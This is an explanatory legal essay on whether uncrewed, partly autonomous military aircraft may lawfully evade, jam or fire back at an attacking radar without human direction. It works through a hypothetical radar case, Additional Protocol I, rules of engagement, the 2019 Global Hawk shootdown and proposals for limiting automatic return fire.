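# Can automated aircraft respond lawfully to attack without further human direction?

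## Automated responses to attack and the rules that govern them

An automated aircraft has no crew aboard and can carry out some or all of its functions, sometimes including the use of weapons, without a person directing each step. The United States tested munitions on what it then called remotely piloted vehicles in the early 1970s, dropped the programme, and returned to the idea about twenty years later. On 16 February 2001 it fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator drone for the first time, and it sent armed Predators to Afghanistan shortly after the attacks of 11 September. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, counted at least 20 countries with armed drones.

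A pilot who sees a missile coming turns, releases decoys and perhaps fires back, within seconds and on his or her own judgement. An uncrewed aircraft must either respond by itself or wait for an operator's decision over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs what the aircraft may do by itself. It is the set of international rules on the conduct of fighting once an armed conflict exists.

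No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none is close to being agreed. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, ended a five-day conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the states settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. General rules therefore govern these weapons, and most of them are in Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes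 the text as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

### Degrees of human control

A person releases the weapons of a remotely piloted aircraft from a distance. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive also describes two types of system that give a person more control. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

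Academic writers prefer the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that "in the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous operation and "on the loop" to operator supervision. If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does. For this reason, the American definition counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, however attentive the supervisor is.

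A drone can fly itself while a person still decides what it attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones that could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal and pick out targets with onboard cameras and software, but operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can run an entire mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator must make the final call each time the drone finds a potential target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on a choice to let it act alone. It therefore makes sense to apply labels such as "on the loop" to each function rather than to the whole aircraft.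 For example, one drone might dodge missiles automatically, jam radars automatically unless its operator objects, and release a bomb only when a person consents.

The official definition of an autonomous weapon is much wider than most people imagine. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers equipment that has existed for decades, including landmines, missile interceptors, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the emissions of an enemy radar. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radars on its own in the early 1990s. In 2026, a UN group of government experts agreed on a narrower definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which requires that the system be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because it would include systems built only to hit equipment,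 which can kill people when the wreckage of a target falls on an inhabited area. Many air defence systems fit this description.

### The radar case

In a hypothetical case, two states are at war. One state's radar, beside a village, tracks the other's uncrewed aircraft, and a launcher 20 km from the aircraft fires a missile at it. The missile averages 800 metres per second, so it will reach the aircraft in 25 seconds.

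The missile comes 800 metres closer every second. If an operator takes ten seconds to study the picture and answer, the missile comes 8 km closer and the aircraft has 15 seconds left. Flying away gives slightly more time. If the aircraft were already flying directly away at 200 metres per second, the missile would gain on it at only 600 metres per second, and the original 25 seconds would become about 33. This kind of threat is realistic. Barrie and colleagues record that in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenia had placed an S-300, a large air-defence missile system, in the village of Shushikend near the front. Azerbaijan destroyed it with loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it.

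The aircraft in the radar case has five possible defensive responses. They run here from the legally easiest to the hardest.

An automated aircraft under attack can evade by turning, diving or putting a hill between itself and the radar. Most of Protocol I's targeting rules apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Evasion is not an act of violence, so those rules do not cover it. The only duty that applies during the manoeuvre is the general one in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations.

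The aircraft can **jam or decoy**. Azerbaijan had bought a Turkish system, KORAL, that records a radar's signal digitally and uses it to jam or deceive the radar. It also used old An-2 transport aircraft as bait. A pilot took off, parachuted out, and left the aircraft to fly on towards the Armenian defences so that they would switch on and reveal themselves. Article 37 of the Protocol lists decoys and misinformation among the lawful ruses of war, but it prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by first inviting him to believe that the law protects you. A decoy that imitates a larger warplane is a ruse, but a drone that transmitted an airliner's identity so that the radar crew held their fire, and then bombed them, would be feigning civilian status, which the Article gives as an example of perfidy.

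It can **destroy the incoming missile**. This is the first of these responses to involve violence, and Article 49 makes no exception for violence in defence. But the missile carries no one, and its behaviour leaves little doubt about its purpose. Most navies have long had automatic guns for this task. The remaining concern is where the pieces fall. The Protocol's rules for protecting civilians cover air warfare that may affect people on land, and Article 57 separately requires parties fighting in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses.

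The aircraft can **strike the radar or the launcher**. Azerbaijan used armed drones and loitering munitions to attack Armenian radars and launchers on a large scale in 2020, and Armenia reportedly lost 60 surface-to-air missile systems in the first two weeks. The legal difficulty is much greater for this response, because the explosion happens on the ground, next to a village, at a spot that a machine has identified. The strike may also come too late to save the aircraft. If the aircraft fires an equally fast missile at the launcher at the instant of the enemy launch, both missiles take 25 seconds and arrive together. The return shot can prevent the hit only if the enemy's missile depends on equipment at the launch site for guidance and the return shot forces that equipment off the air sooner. A strike on the launcher therefore mostly protects against the next missile.

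Last, the aircraft can **strike the people who operate the radar**. Any hit on an occupied radar vehicle may kill its crew, but here the aircraft would be aiming at the people themselves, perhaps as they ran from the vehicle. It would have to distinguish soldiers from villagers, and soldiers still fighting from those who had surrendered or lay wounded. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article that defends the lawfulness of many autonomous weapons, describes recognizing a tank or a jet fighter as "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". It is also optimistic that software can classify people by matching uniforms and raised hands, but largely in wars where fighters dress as fighters.

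Circumstances can change this order. An interception over a crowded city may endanger more civilians than a strike on a radar in an empty desert. But the order holds fairly well as a ranking of what a machine must get right, because evasion requires the aircraft to know that something is coming, while firing at a person requires a judgement about who that person is and what they are doing.

### Three separate questions

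Arguments about these responses often go wrong because the word "self-defence" turns up in three different conversations.

The UN Charter governs whether a state may resort to force at all, and the preamble of Protocol I restates every state's duty under the Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force against others. The law of armed conflict governs how force may be used once fighting has begun. The preamble keeps these questions separate by stating that the rules apply in full to everyone they protect, whatever the "nature or origin of the armed conflict" and whatever cause each side claims to serve. The village beside the radar therefore has the same protection whichever side the aircraft belongs to, and even a state that is entirely in the right about the war gains no extra latitude in choosing targets.

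The rest of the debate is about rules of engagement, a state's orders to its own forces on when and how they may use force. These orders commonly allow a commander to defend a unit and nearby friendly forces against a hostile act, meaning an actual attack, or hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force that the commander infers from conduct. Soldiers call this unit self-defence. In the radar case, the launch is plainly a hostile act. The tracking before it is more ambiguous, but if the radar had switched from following the aircraft to guiding a weapon, many commanders would have inferred hostile intent from that alone. It is disputed whether an uncrewed aircraft can rely on unit self-defence at all.

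Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. A government may require an operator's consent for every shot at the ground, even where the law would allow an automatic one, because it fears escalation, hitting friendly forces or bad publicity. The Altius drones, likewise, can do more than their owner lets them do. Rules of engagement cannot permit what the law forbids, so an order to return fire whenever a radar locks on does not make a strike lawful if the Protocol prohibits it. An aircraft programmed only with its rules of engagement would comply with the law only as far as those rules incorporated it.

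### What Protocol I requires

Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 52 defines a military objective in two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The second part means that an object's status can change from moment to moment. A radar that guides missiles easily meets both parts while it is working, but might meet neither once it is wrecked. Any object that does not meet the definition is a civilian object. If there is doubt about whether a building that normally serves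 civilians, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is contributing to the fighting, the attacker must presume that it is not. Under Article 50, a person of doubtful status is likewise presumed to be a civilian.

Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Its rule of proportionality makes an attack unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

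The Protocol gives no formula for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive". An attacker must weigh expected civilian deaths and damage against expected military advantage, though the two have no common unit. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses that an attacker may lawfully proceed knowing that civilians will die, provided that the target is military, the attacker has kept the harm as low as possible, and the harm is proportionate.

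The Protocol gives both sides duties to protect the villagers beside the radar. Article 58 requires each party to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Under Article 51, however, one side's breach does not release the other from its own obligations. Even if the enemy had put the radar there to use the villagers as a shield, the aircraft's owner would still have to take all the required precautions to protect them.

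Those precautions are in Article 57, which imposes most of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. Even after the decision, someone must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. Attacks that may affect civilians require an effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and 25 seconds is hardly enough time to give one. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

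The word "feasible" is important because it limits the duty to what is practicable, and an aircraft with 25 seconds cannot do what a planning staff does in a week. The Article does not set a minimum time for verification, but it also does not excuse verification because time is short.

Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight (*hors de combat*). It covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. The protection lasts only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It applies if an attacker recognises the person's condition or should recognise it in the circumstances, so an honest failure to notice is not always a defence. People who surrender must make their intention clear. Soldiers do this by laying down their arms and raising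 their hands, and even an aircraft can signal surrender by waggling its wings. Incapacity is harder to recognise because an unconscious person cannot give a signal.

### Which rules bind a state outside the treaty

The United States signed Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it; President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". A state outside a treaty may still owe the same duties under customary international law, which arises from a general and consistent practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A customary rule binds every state except those that persistently objected while it was forming. The ICRC explains in its online casebook that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to both civil wars and wars between states, so they cover more conflicts than the Protocol does.

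There is little disagreement about the core of Articles 48 and 51. *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019), an Air Force lawyer's compilation of American officials' statements on each Article, shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff found Article 48 acceptable and that Defense Department lawyers described the ban on targeting civilians as already part of customary law. The State Department has supported the principle of proportionality, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. American reservations concern the drafting more than the principle. For example, the United States agrees that civilians lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but denies that Article 51's wording on this point reflects customary law.

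For decades the United States rejected the presumption that persons and objects are civilian in cases of doubt, and until 2023 the *Manual* stated that customary law contained no such presumption. The Defense Department reversed its position in July 2023. Under the revised *Manual*, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, a rule the Department presents as its view of customary law. In *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2024), the law teacher James Schoettler calls the change remarkable. He asks whether the Department can commit the whole government to it, since the *Manual* states only the Department's views and the Department reserves the right to change them. He still expects most experts to treat it as the American position.

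The ICRC matches Article 57, on precautions, paragraph by paragraph to Rules 15 to 21 of its 2005 study of customary law. Rule 47 covers people who are *hors de combat*, the subject of Article 41. The United States has never accepted the study as a whole, so it treats these rules as evidence of custom rather than a definitive statement of it. The duty to verify targets has firmer US support, because the 2023 revision added a section to the *Manual* on feasible precautions to confirm that a target is a military objective. When it announced the revision, the Department of Defense also said that the law does not prevent "commanders and other personnel" from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of the information they have.

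## Whether an aircraft with no crew may use force in self-defence

In the early 2000s, when the Predator was the only armed drone in American service, Lieutenant Commander John Klein of the US Navy argued in *The Problematic Nexus* that such an aircraft has no inherent right to defend itself. He took the "self" in "unit self-defence" to mean a person or persons, not equipment, but conceded that the point was open to debate.

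According to Klein, if the radar of an unknown missile battery tracks an aircraft in peacetime, the crew could attack the site before it fires, because the tracking displays hostile intent. If the crew learns of the battery only when a missile is already climbing towards them, they could attack because the launch is a hostile act. Klein thought self-defence would justify neither attack if the aircraft had no crew, because nobody would be in physical danger.

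Klein allowed two exceptions. If an uncrewed aircraft had strategic importance, the government could designate it a national asset and defend it as part of national self-defence. Commanders could also list it as "mission essential equipment" in the supplemental rules for a particular operation. He recommended the second label for all armed drones until factories could produce them in significant numbers. The protection would lapse as the aircraft became cheap, so on his reasoning many of the small drones now in service would have none.

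### What the American rules cover

The standing rules of engagement for US forces, issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as CJCSI 3121.01B, make unit self-defence an "inherent right and obligation" of commanders. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, observed that a US military aircraft illuminated by a fire-control radar may be entitled to destroy the radar with an anti-radiation missile. He asked whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority. He had no opinion on the answer, but expected that someone would have to interpret or rewrite the rules.

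The wording gives more support to self-defence by an uncrewed aircraft than Klein's reading suggests. In *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, Charles Trumbull quotes the 2000 edition, which defined unit self-defence as defending "a particular US force element, including individual personnel thereof". If a force element includes its personnel, it presumably consists of more than its personnel. Trumbull also cites the military lawyer Hans Boddens Hosang, who counts a single ship or aircraft as a unit. The right also belongs to the commander, who is a person whether or not he or she is aboard.

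The definition of a hostile act is less helpful. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) gives the American definition as force against "U.S. forces or designated persons or property", or conduct that directly impedes the forces' mission. A drone that counts as part of the forces is covered without being designated, but if it counts only as property, someone must designate it first, which is more or less what Klein advised. Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer writing in the Naval Law Review (2021), notes that the Pentagon classifies its uncrewed aircraft as military aircraft and claims for them all the navigational rights of crewed ones. That favours treating them as part of the forces.

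These are only rules of engagement, however, and lawyers disagree about the legal basis for unit self-defence. *Unit Self-Defence*, a 2014 paper by two Australian air force officers, Henderson and Cavanagh, argues that the term has no independent legal basis and combines three things: a delegation to commanders of a limited part of the state's own right of self-defence, a reminder to soldiers that criminal law lets them protect themselves and other people, and an order to use force when certain triggers occur. If an aircraft has no crew and no friendly forces are nearby, the criminal-law element provides no basis for force, and the order needs some other law to support it. That leaves the state's own right, which depends on whether shooting down a drone amounts to an attack on the state.

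Trumbull argues that unit self-defence comes from customary international law and does not derive from the national right of self-defence, partly because the 2000 American rules described the two as separate. Under his theory, a commander would not have to show that a whole nation was under attack. But customary law depends on state practice, and states have rarely defended aircraft with nobody aboard.

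Corn (2016) offers a third view in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, objecting to the idea that soldiers on operations exercise a private right of self-preservation. They act for the state, which decides what force they may use. If Corn is right, it was a mistake to look for a personal "self". He thinks it reasonable to assume that an attack on a navy ship is an attack on the nation, but that a bandit raid on a platoon handing out food is not. A large surveillance drone over international waters resembles the ship. For lesser incidents, Corn would apply the domestic and human rights law that governs state agents, and human rights law generally allows them to kill only to protect life. A small drone might therefore have no more right to fire at an occupied radar than Klein would give it.

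### In war and outside it

Most of this argument no longer matters once two states are at war, because combatants may use force against enemy forces without waiting for a threat. In the radar case, the enemy's radar is normally a military objective, so the aircraft's owner could attack it before it had tracked anything. Klein's restriction would not protect the radar, since the attacker would not need to plead self-defence. Trumbull accordingly confines his article mainly to peacetime and says that unit self-defence matters less in an armed conflict.

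Self-defence is still relevant in some wartime situations. Trumbull mentions attacks by civilians whose conduct does not amount to direct participation in hostilities. It is also relevant when commanders restrict offensive strikes. From 2009 the NATO command in Afghanistan limited air strikes in heavily populated areas, among other measures, to reduce civilian deaths. According to Gaston, these directives did not restrict how American troops could respond to hostile intent in the same way as they restricted allied troops, because US rules treat such responses as part of an inherent right of self-defence. Self-defence can also be relevant when third countries are involved. In June 2017, during its campaign against Islamic State in Syria, the United States attacked an Iranian armed drone and a Syrian fighter jet, and justified the strikes by hostile intent or by the need to protect its trainers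 and allied rebels on the ground.

The UN Charter forbids force between states unless the Security Council has authorised it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Outside an armed conflict, a drone tracked by another state's radar along a disputed border could therefore lawfully attack that radar only in self-defence, unless the Security Council had authorised force.

An aircraft that chooses its own response therefore needs correct information about whether a war is going on. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (*Yale Journal of International Law*, 2020), Nathan Leys compares the problem to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they did not know that their governments had already signed a peace treaty. Leys proposes a switch that headquarters could operate over a radio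 link too weak to steer the weapon but good enough to signal whether hostilities continue. If even that link failed, a timer would return the weapon to a defensive setting after, say, 72 hours. He accepts that the enemy might hack the switch, or that the timer might keep a weapon from firing when it could lawfully do so, but he prefers these risks to that of restarting a war.

### The Global Hawk and the state's right of self-defence

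On 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $176 million, over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, but the United States said it was in international airspace. President Trump reportedly ordered strikes on Iran but called them off, and the United States reportedly carried out cyber operations against Iranian missile launch systems instead.

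In August 2019 the United States told the Security Council that the shootdown was one of a series of "escalating hostile acts". In January 2020, when justifying the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, it called the shootdown an "armed attack", the phrase in Article 51 of the UN Charter that triggers a state's right of self-defence. The United States had therefore claimed that destroying an aircraft with no one aboard can entitle its owner to use force.

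American allies did not adopt the claim. Stamper recounts that Britain called for de-escalation and offered no view on the law. No government came closer to endorsing the claim than Israel, whose prime minister urged support for American efforts against Iranian provocations. A UN human rights investigator called the "armed attack" label "questionable". The United States had not used that label after earlier incidents, such as when Iranian jets fired at a Predator in 2012 and missed. Writing in 2021, Stamper knew of no other state that had lost an uncrewed craft in this way in peacetime, and of none that had ruled out treating such a loss as an armed attack.

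The silence reflects an older dispute about how serious an attack must be to permit self-defence. The International Court of Justice reserves "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, although it has left open whether the mining of one warship might be enough. The United States recognises no such threshold. In a 2012 speech quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* (2023), the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. The loss of the Global Hawk almost automatically counts as an armed attack under the American test, but it is doubtful that it does under the Court's. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson thought the American claim was weaker because no one could have died.

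Stamper concludes that destroying an uncrewed craft can be an armed attack in some circumstances, and that limits on how a state responds are more useful than limits on what counts as an attack. Customary law requires the response to be necessary and proportionate, among other things. She would make necessity easier to show when the craft is military, when its loss would wreck a mission, or when its capture would expose secret equipment. Under her approach, Klein's two exceptions affect how easily a state can show necessity.

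She concludes that a state should be able to use an uncrewed aircraft's defensive weapons against an immediate attack on that aircraft, which she calls an "on-the-spot" threat. This may only require destroying the incoming missile, and she thinks it highly unlikely to be disproportionate or to start a war. The state should give warnings first if time allows. She is much warier of using force in anticipation of an attack, because the possible loss of a single machine is hard to describe as irreparable harm. When only the uncrewed aircraft is at risk, she thinks states should hold back unless an attack is about to begin, under way or only just over.

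### Inferring hostile intent

Anticipatory self-defence means using force before the other side's attack has landed. Lawyers who accept it usually cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British troops burned on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because Canadian rebels had been using it. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A missile in flight easily meets this test. A radar that has only detected the aircraft probably does not, and a radar that has switched to guiding a weapon falls between the two.

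Armies differ on how immediate a threat must be before soldiers may use force in self-defence. Gaston interviewed more than 75 soldiers, military lawyers and observers about American, French, German and British practice in Afghanistan. Under American rules, either a hostile act or hostile intent triggers the inherent right of self-defence, and an imminent threat does not have to be immediate. The three European armies take their soldiers' right of self-defence from domestic criminal law and limit it to attacks that are under way or about to happen. Their troops could respond to a less immediate threat only under a separate rule of engagement, which commanders could withhold. A German military lawyer told Gaston that hostile intent was a basis for "offensive targeting" and that the American view of it as self-defence was specific to the United States.

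Two allied drones on the same patrol might therefore need different software. If a radar tracked both, the tracking could be grounds for self-defence by the American drone, while the German drone might need its commander's permission to treat the radar as a target. A right that comes from the criminal law on protecting oneself and other people is also hard to apply to an aircraft with no one aboard.

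The American approach gives soldiers more freedom, but one investigator told Gaston that the way US troops applied the concepts of self-defence and hostile intent was among the main causes of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Soldiers had to decide whether a man digging by a road was planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. Before an air strike in February 2010, an American crew inferred from the movement of some vehicles and intercepted radio talk that an attack was coming, but the vehicles were carrying civilians. Switching on a fire-control radar has fewer innocent explanations than digging by a road, but radar crews also do it to train, to test the equipment or to warn an aircraft away.

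In October 2023 American forces in Syria had to make such an inference about a drone. Armed Turkish drones had bombed Kurdish fighters inside a zone that the United States had declared restricted, and one of them came back, heading towards American troops. The Americans called Turkish officers about a dozen times and warned that they would fire. After about ten minutes, when the drone was within 550 yards of the troops, an F-16 shot it down. The Pentagon said afterwards that it had no indication that Turkey had been targeting Americans. The Lieber Institute article defends the decision because the forces could genuinely and reasonably believe, on what they knew at the time, that the threat was imminent, though it accepts that others could reasonably disagree. Software could check the drone's position, its course and whether it continued despite warnings. The calls to Turkish officers would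 be harder to automate, and the aircraft in the radar case would not have time for them, because it has only 25 seconds.

### When a machine does the inferring

Lawyers often ask whether a person who fired in self-defence honestly and reasonably believed there was a threat. A machine cannot hold beliefs honestly or dishonestly, so the nearest equivalent is the state of mind of the people who set its threshold for firing and switched it on. They could be dishonest, for instance, if they sent the machine out knowing that it often misclassified training exercises as attacks.

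Reasonableness is easier to translate, because engineers can measure how often a system is wrong. But the share of alarms that are false depends on how often radar locks precede a launch where the aircraft is flying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software raises the alarm for 95% of locks that precede a launch and for 2% of harmless ones. In a tense peacetime month, 1,000 locks occur and 5 precede a launch. The software raises about 5 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so about one alarm in five is real. In a war in which 500 of 1,000 locks precede a launch, the same software raises 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are real. A commander who relied on wartime test results to justify automatic fire in peacetime would be acting unreasonably.

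Leys expects the law to stop considering the machine's state of mind. An investigator can ask a soldier why she fired, but a complex AI system cannot give a complete and comprehensible account of its decision. He argues that courts should ask only whether the threat was in fact instant and overwhelming. The International Court of Justice already leans this way. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, it called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Leys may be too quick to drop the subjective inquiry, because investigators can still interview the people who tested and activated the weapon. His argument is stronger for state responsibility than for individual guilt.

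Leys argues that under an objective test, a state that fires at a threat that does not exist has no valid claim of self-defence, however reasonable the error, because the force was not necessary. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew, relying on the ship's computerised Aegis system, had mistaken for a military aircraft. Leys expects more such errors as decisions are made faster and with less human involvement. A government might try to escape responsibility by arguing that a malfunctioning machine's act was not the state's act. Leys sees the appeal, since blaming a glitch can also help two governments back away from a war, but he is more attracted to a scheme by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, under which the state would pay compensation without having to accept moral blame.

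A state that claims self-defence must also show that the attack occurred. Leys points out that Israel's Harpy destroys itself in the attack, along with its record of why it attacked, unless it has sent the data elsewhere. Before an autonomous weapon fires in anticipation of an attack, he would require it to preserve everything relevant to its decision. The recording would show what the sensors picked up, but might not show why the software classified it as a threat.

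### Absorbing the first blow

Leys's boldest proposal is to forbid drone swarms to fire first in their own defence during a crisis short of war. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and can keep working after losing some of their number. He imagines one patrolling a disputed border when a missile battery's radar locks on to it. The swarm calculates that the battery's missile will destroy between 5 and 10% of its aircraft. It may evade, but it may not fire at the missile or the launch site until the missile has exploded. The ban would not apply if the attack threatened human life.

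The rule has considerable advantages. After the explosion nobody can doubt that an attack took place, so a false alarm cannot start a war, and the response can match the actual damage. Waiting also gives people time to intervene. The drawback is the loss of a few machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin bases a design argument on the same observation, that a robot can hold its fire because it has no life to lose.

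The loss from absorbing the first blow, though, depends on whether the aircraft is part of a swarm. If a hundred small drones are flying together, the missile in Leys's example destroys between five and ten of them. A Global Hawk flying alone would be destroyed. Leys limits his rule to swarms, and it would be a mistake to extend it to every uncrewed aircraft.

Leys also goes too far in forbidding the swarm to shoot at the missile. He urges restraint because force could endanger people on the other side and cause escalation, but an interception in empty airspace carries little risk of either. Stamper's rule, which would allow the interception, is better, provided that the system can tell a missile from an aircraft with people in it. That ability can't be taken for granted, since the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. Leys's rule makes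 much more sense for the launch site, where returning fire may kill someone.

### Whether an empty aircraft needs to fire back

Klein's argument is easiest to defend as a point about necessity. A crew under fire may have to shoot to survive, whereas an aircraft with no crew that fires the same shot might kill a radar crew to save equipment. Leys thinks proportionality may require a machine to hold its fire when an attack threatens only the machine and returning fire would endanger people. In the radar case, the return shot might also come too late to save the equipment.

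American officials and officers also seem to distinguish between attacks on crewed and uncrewed aircraft. President Trump said that the absence of a pilot in the Global Hawk "made a big, big difference" to his decision to cancel the strikes. In a war game Stamper describes, every team of US military personnel approved strikes on the attacking state when a pilot was killed, but none did when only a drone was destroyed.

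This restraint could invite more attacks, but deterrence is a weak reason for automatic strikes against ground targets. Stamper quotes the observation that uncrewed systems make tempting targets because they "have no mothers". William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, argued more generally that states would make more small attacks if these gave no right of self-defence. A government can still deter attacks on its drones without having each drone shoot back within seconds. It can protest, demand compensation, impose sanctions or, if the attacks continue, use force after deliberation.

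A better reply to Klein is that the aircraft may be protecting other people, in which case its lack of a crew doesn't matter. Stamper gives the example of a drone flying with an aircraft carrier group through a strait, where whoever shoots it down may be about to attack the ships. If a transport plane full of soldiers were following the drone in the radar case and could not turn back in time, destroying the launcher might save them. The American standing rules already cover the defence of other US forces in the vicinity, and both Klein and Leys leave room for defending people.

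The danger is that "vicinity" can be read very broadly. Gaston found that for aircraft it could include every American or partner soldier in a large area of operations. In March 2016 the United States killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters at a training camp in Somalia, and justified the strike as defence against an imminent attack on forces affiliated with its own troops there. An aircraft whose software used so broad a definition could treat almost any hostile radar as a threat to somebody. An automatic strike could be justified as defence of others only if the aircraft had information that particular people were within the hostile weapon's range, that an attack on them was imminent, and that they could not move out of the way.

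## How the targeting rules apply when a machine fires back

Article 49 of Protocol I makes no exception for defence, so a missile that an aircraft fires back at a radar is an attack, just like a bomb dropped in a planned raid, and all the rules on attacks apply to it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on this Article in its 2001 judgment on the Bosnian Croats Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, and held that who used force first is irrelevant to whether an attack on civilians was unlawful (the passage is reproduced in the Case Matrix Network's collection of war-crimes law). An exception for defence would cover much of the fighting in any war, since both sides regularly shoot at people who are shooting at them.

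It is less obvious who carries out the attack when a machine fires. Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that only a person can commit an "act" of violence. On his view, the weapon merely executes a process, and the attacker is whoever deployed it. The ICRC agrees that a human always makes the decision to attack, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that commanders must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time that it is active. In the radar case, a commander who switches on automatic return fire before take-off would have to apply the rules to a radar that nobody has found yet.

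### The radar as a target

The ICRC counts military radars, like missiles and warships, as military objectives by nature. But the aircraft detects a radio signal, not the vehicle that sends it. Airports and weather services use radars too, and Wood accepts that anti-radiation missiles could home in on civilian ones. A fire-control radar usually transmits differently from an airport's, and a missile launch nearby removes much of the remaining doubt about whether the radar is military.

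A civilian radar that helps the enemy is harder to classify. An airport radar may become a military objective if it passes data to a missile battery, but its signal is the same whether or not it does so. The ICRC thinks generalised target profiles are ill-suited to such objects because their status depends on context. A cautious designer would therefore limit automatic fire to the signals of known military radars and leave decisions about airport radars to people.

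An attack must also be directed at a specific military objective. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a defence of autonomous weapons by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, says that if a weapon can distinguish military aircraft from airliners, it would be unlawful to use it with the relevant sensors switched off where airliners might be flying. By the same reasoning, if the aircraft in the radar case has a camera that can see the radar vehicle, it should not fire on the radio signal alone when villagers are nearby.

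### How much doubt is too much

The presumption in Article 52 covers only objects that normally serve civilians, so it doesn't protect a military radar vehicle. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that it is still unlawful to attack any object on an unreasonable belief that it is military. They think doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. That attacker would consider the available information, the value of the target, the safety of friendly forces and the chance of another opportunity to attack.

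One suggested rule of thumb for a machine is to ask whether a reasonable person with all the information available to the system would fire. Engineers could give each piece of evidence a value. Being the size of a child would lower the probability that a target is a combatant, while firing a weapon would raise it. The system would hold its fire whenever the doubt exceeded a set limit. Commanders could allow more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area.

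Some of these considerations count against automatic return fire. The safety of friendly forces matters less when the aircraft has no crew, and other forces may be able to attack the radar later. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves note that an uncrewed system could wait until someone fires at it, or even sacrifice itself to reveal an enemy. In the radar case, someone has already fired, but the launch proves only that an attack is under way. If there are two transmitters near the village, the aircraft still has to identify which one is guiding the missile.

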